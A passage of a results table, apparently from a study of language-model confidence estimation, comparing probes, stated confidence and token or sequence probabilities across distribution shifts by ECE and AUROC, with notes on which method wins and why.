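| News questions from other outlets | Probe, stated confidence | ECE | Probe | Probe learned to correct overconfidence | Inferred |
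| One programming language to another | Probe, probability of the verdict | AUROC | Probe, narrowly with Qwen | Direction only partly shared | Tested |
| One programming benchmark to another | Probe, probability of the verdict | AUROC | Probability of the verdict | New direction and a weak signal | Partly tested |
| New words or filler text in recall prompts | Probe, gap between top logits | AUROC | Probe in most models | Same prompt structure, weak rival | Inferred |
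| Text before the answer | Sequence probability, stated confidence | AUROC, ECE | Depends on the prompt | Request for a brief answer | Tested |
| Wording of statements, with probes retrained | Probe, P(True) | AUROC | Probe, with Llama-3.1-8B | Weaker signal for both | Tested |
| Nothing (locating the failing step) | Probe, length rule | Hits within two steps | Length rule | Little learned beyond length, or noisy labels | Inferred |
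| One mathematics dataset to another | Token probabilities, raw and with a fitted map | ECE | Raw | Fitting to a single dataset | Tested |
| Filings to news and tweets | Sequence probability, probability of the name | AUROC | Probability of the name | Structural tokens hide doubt | Inferred |
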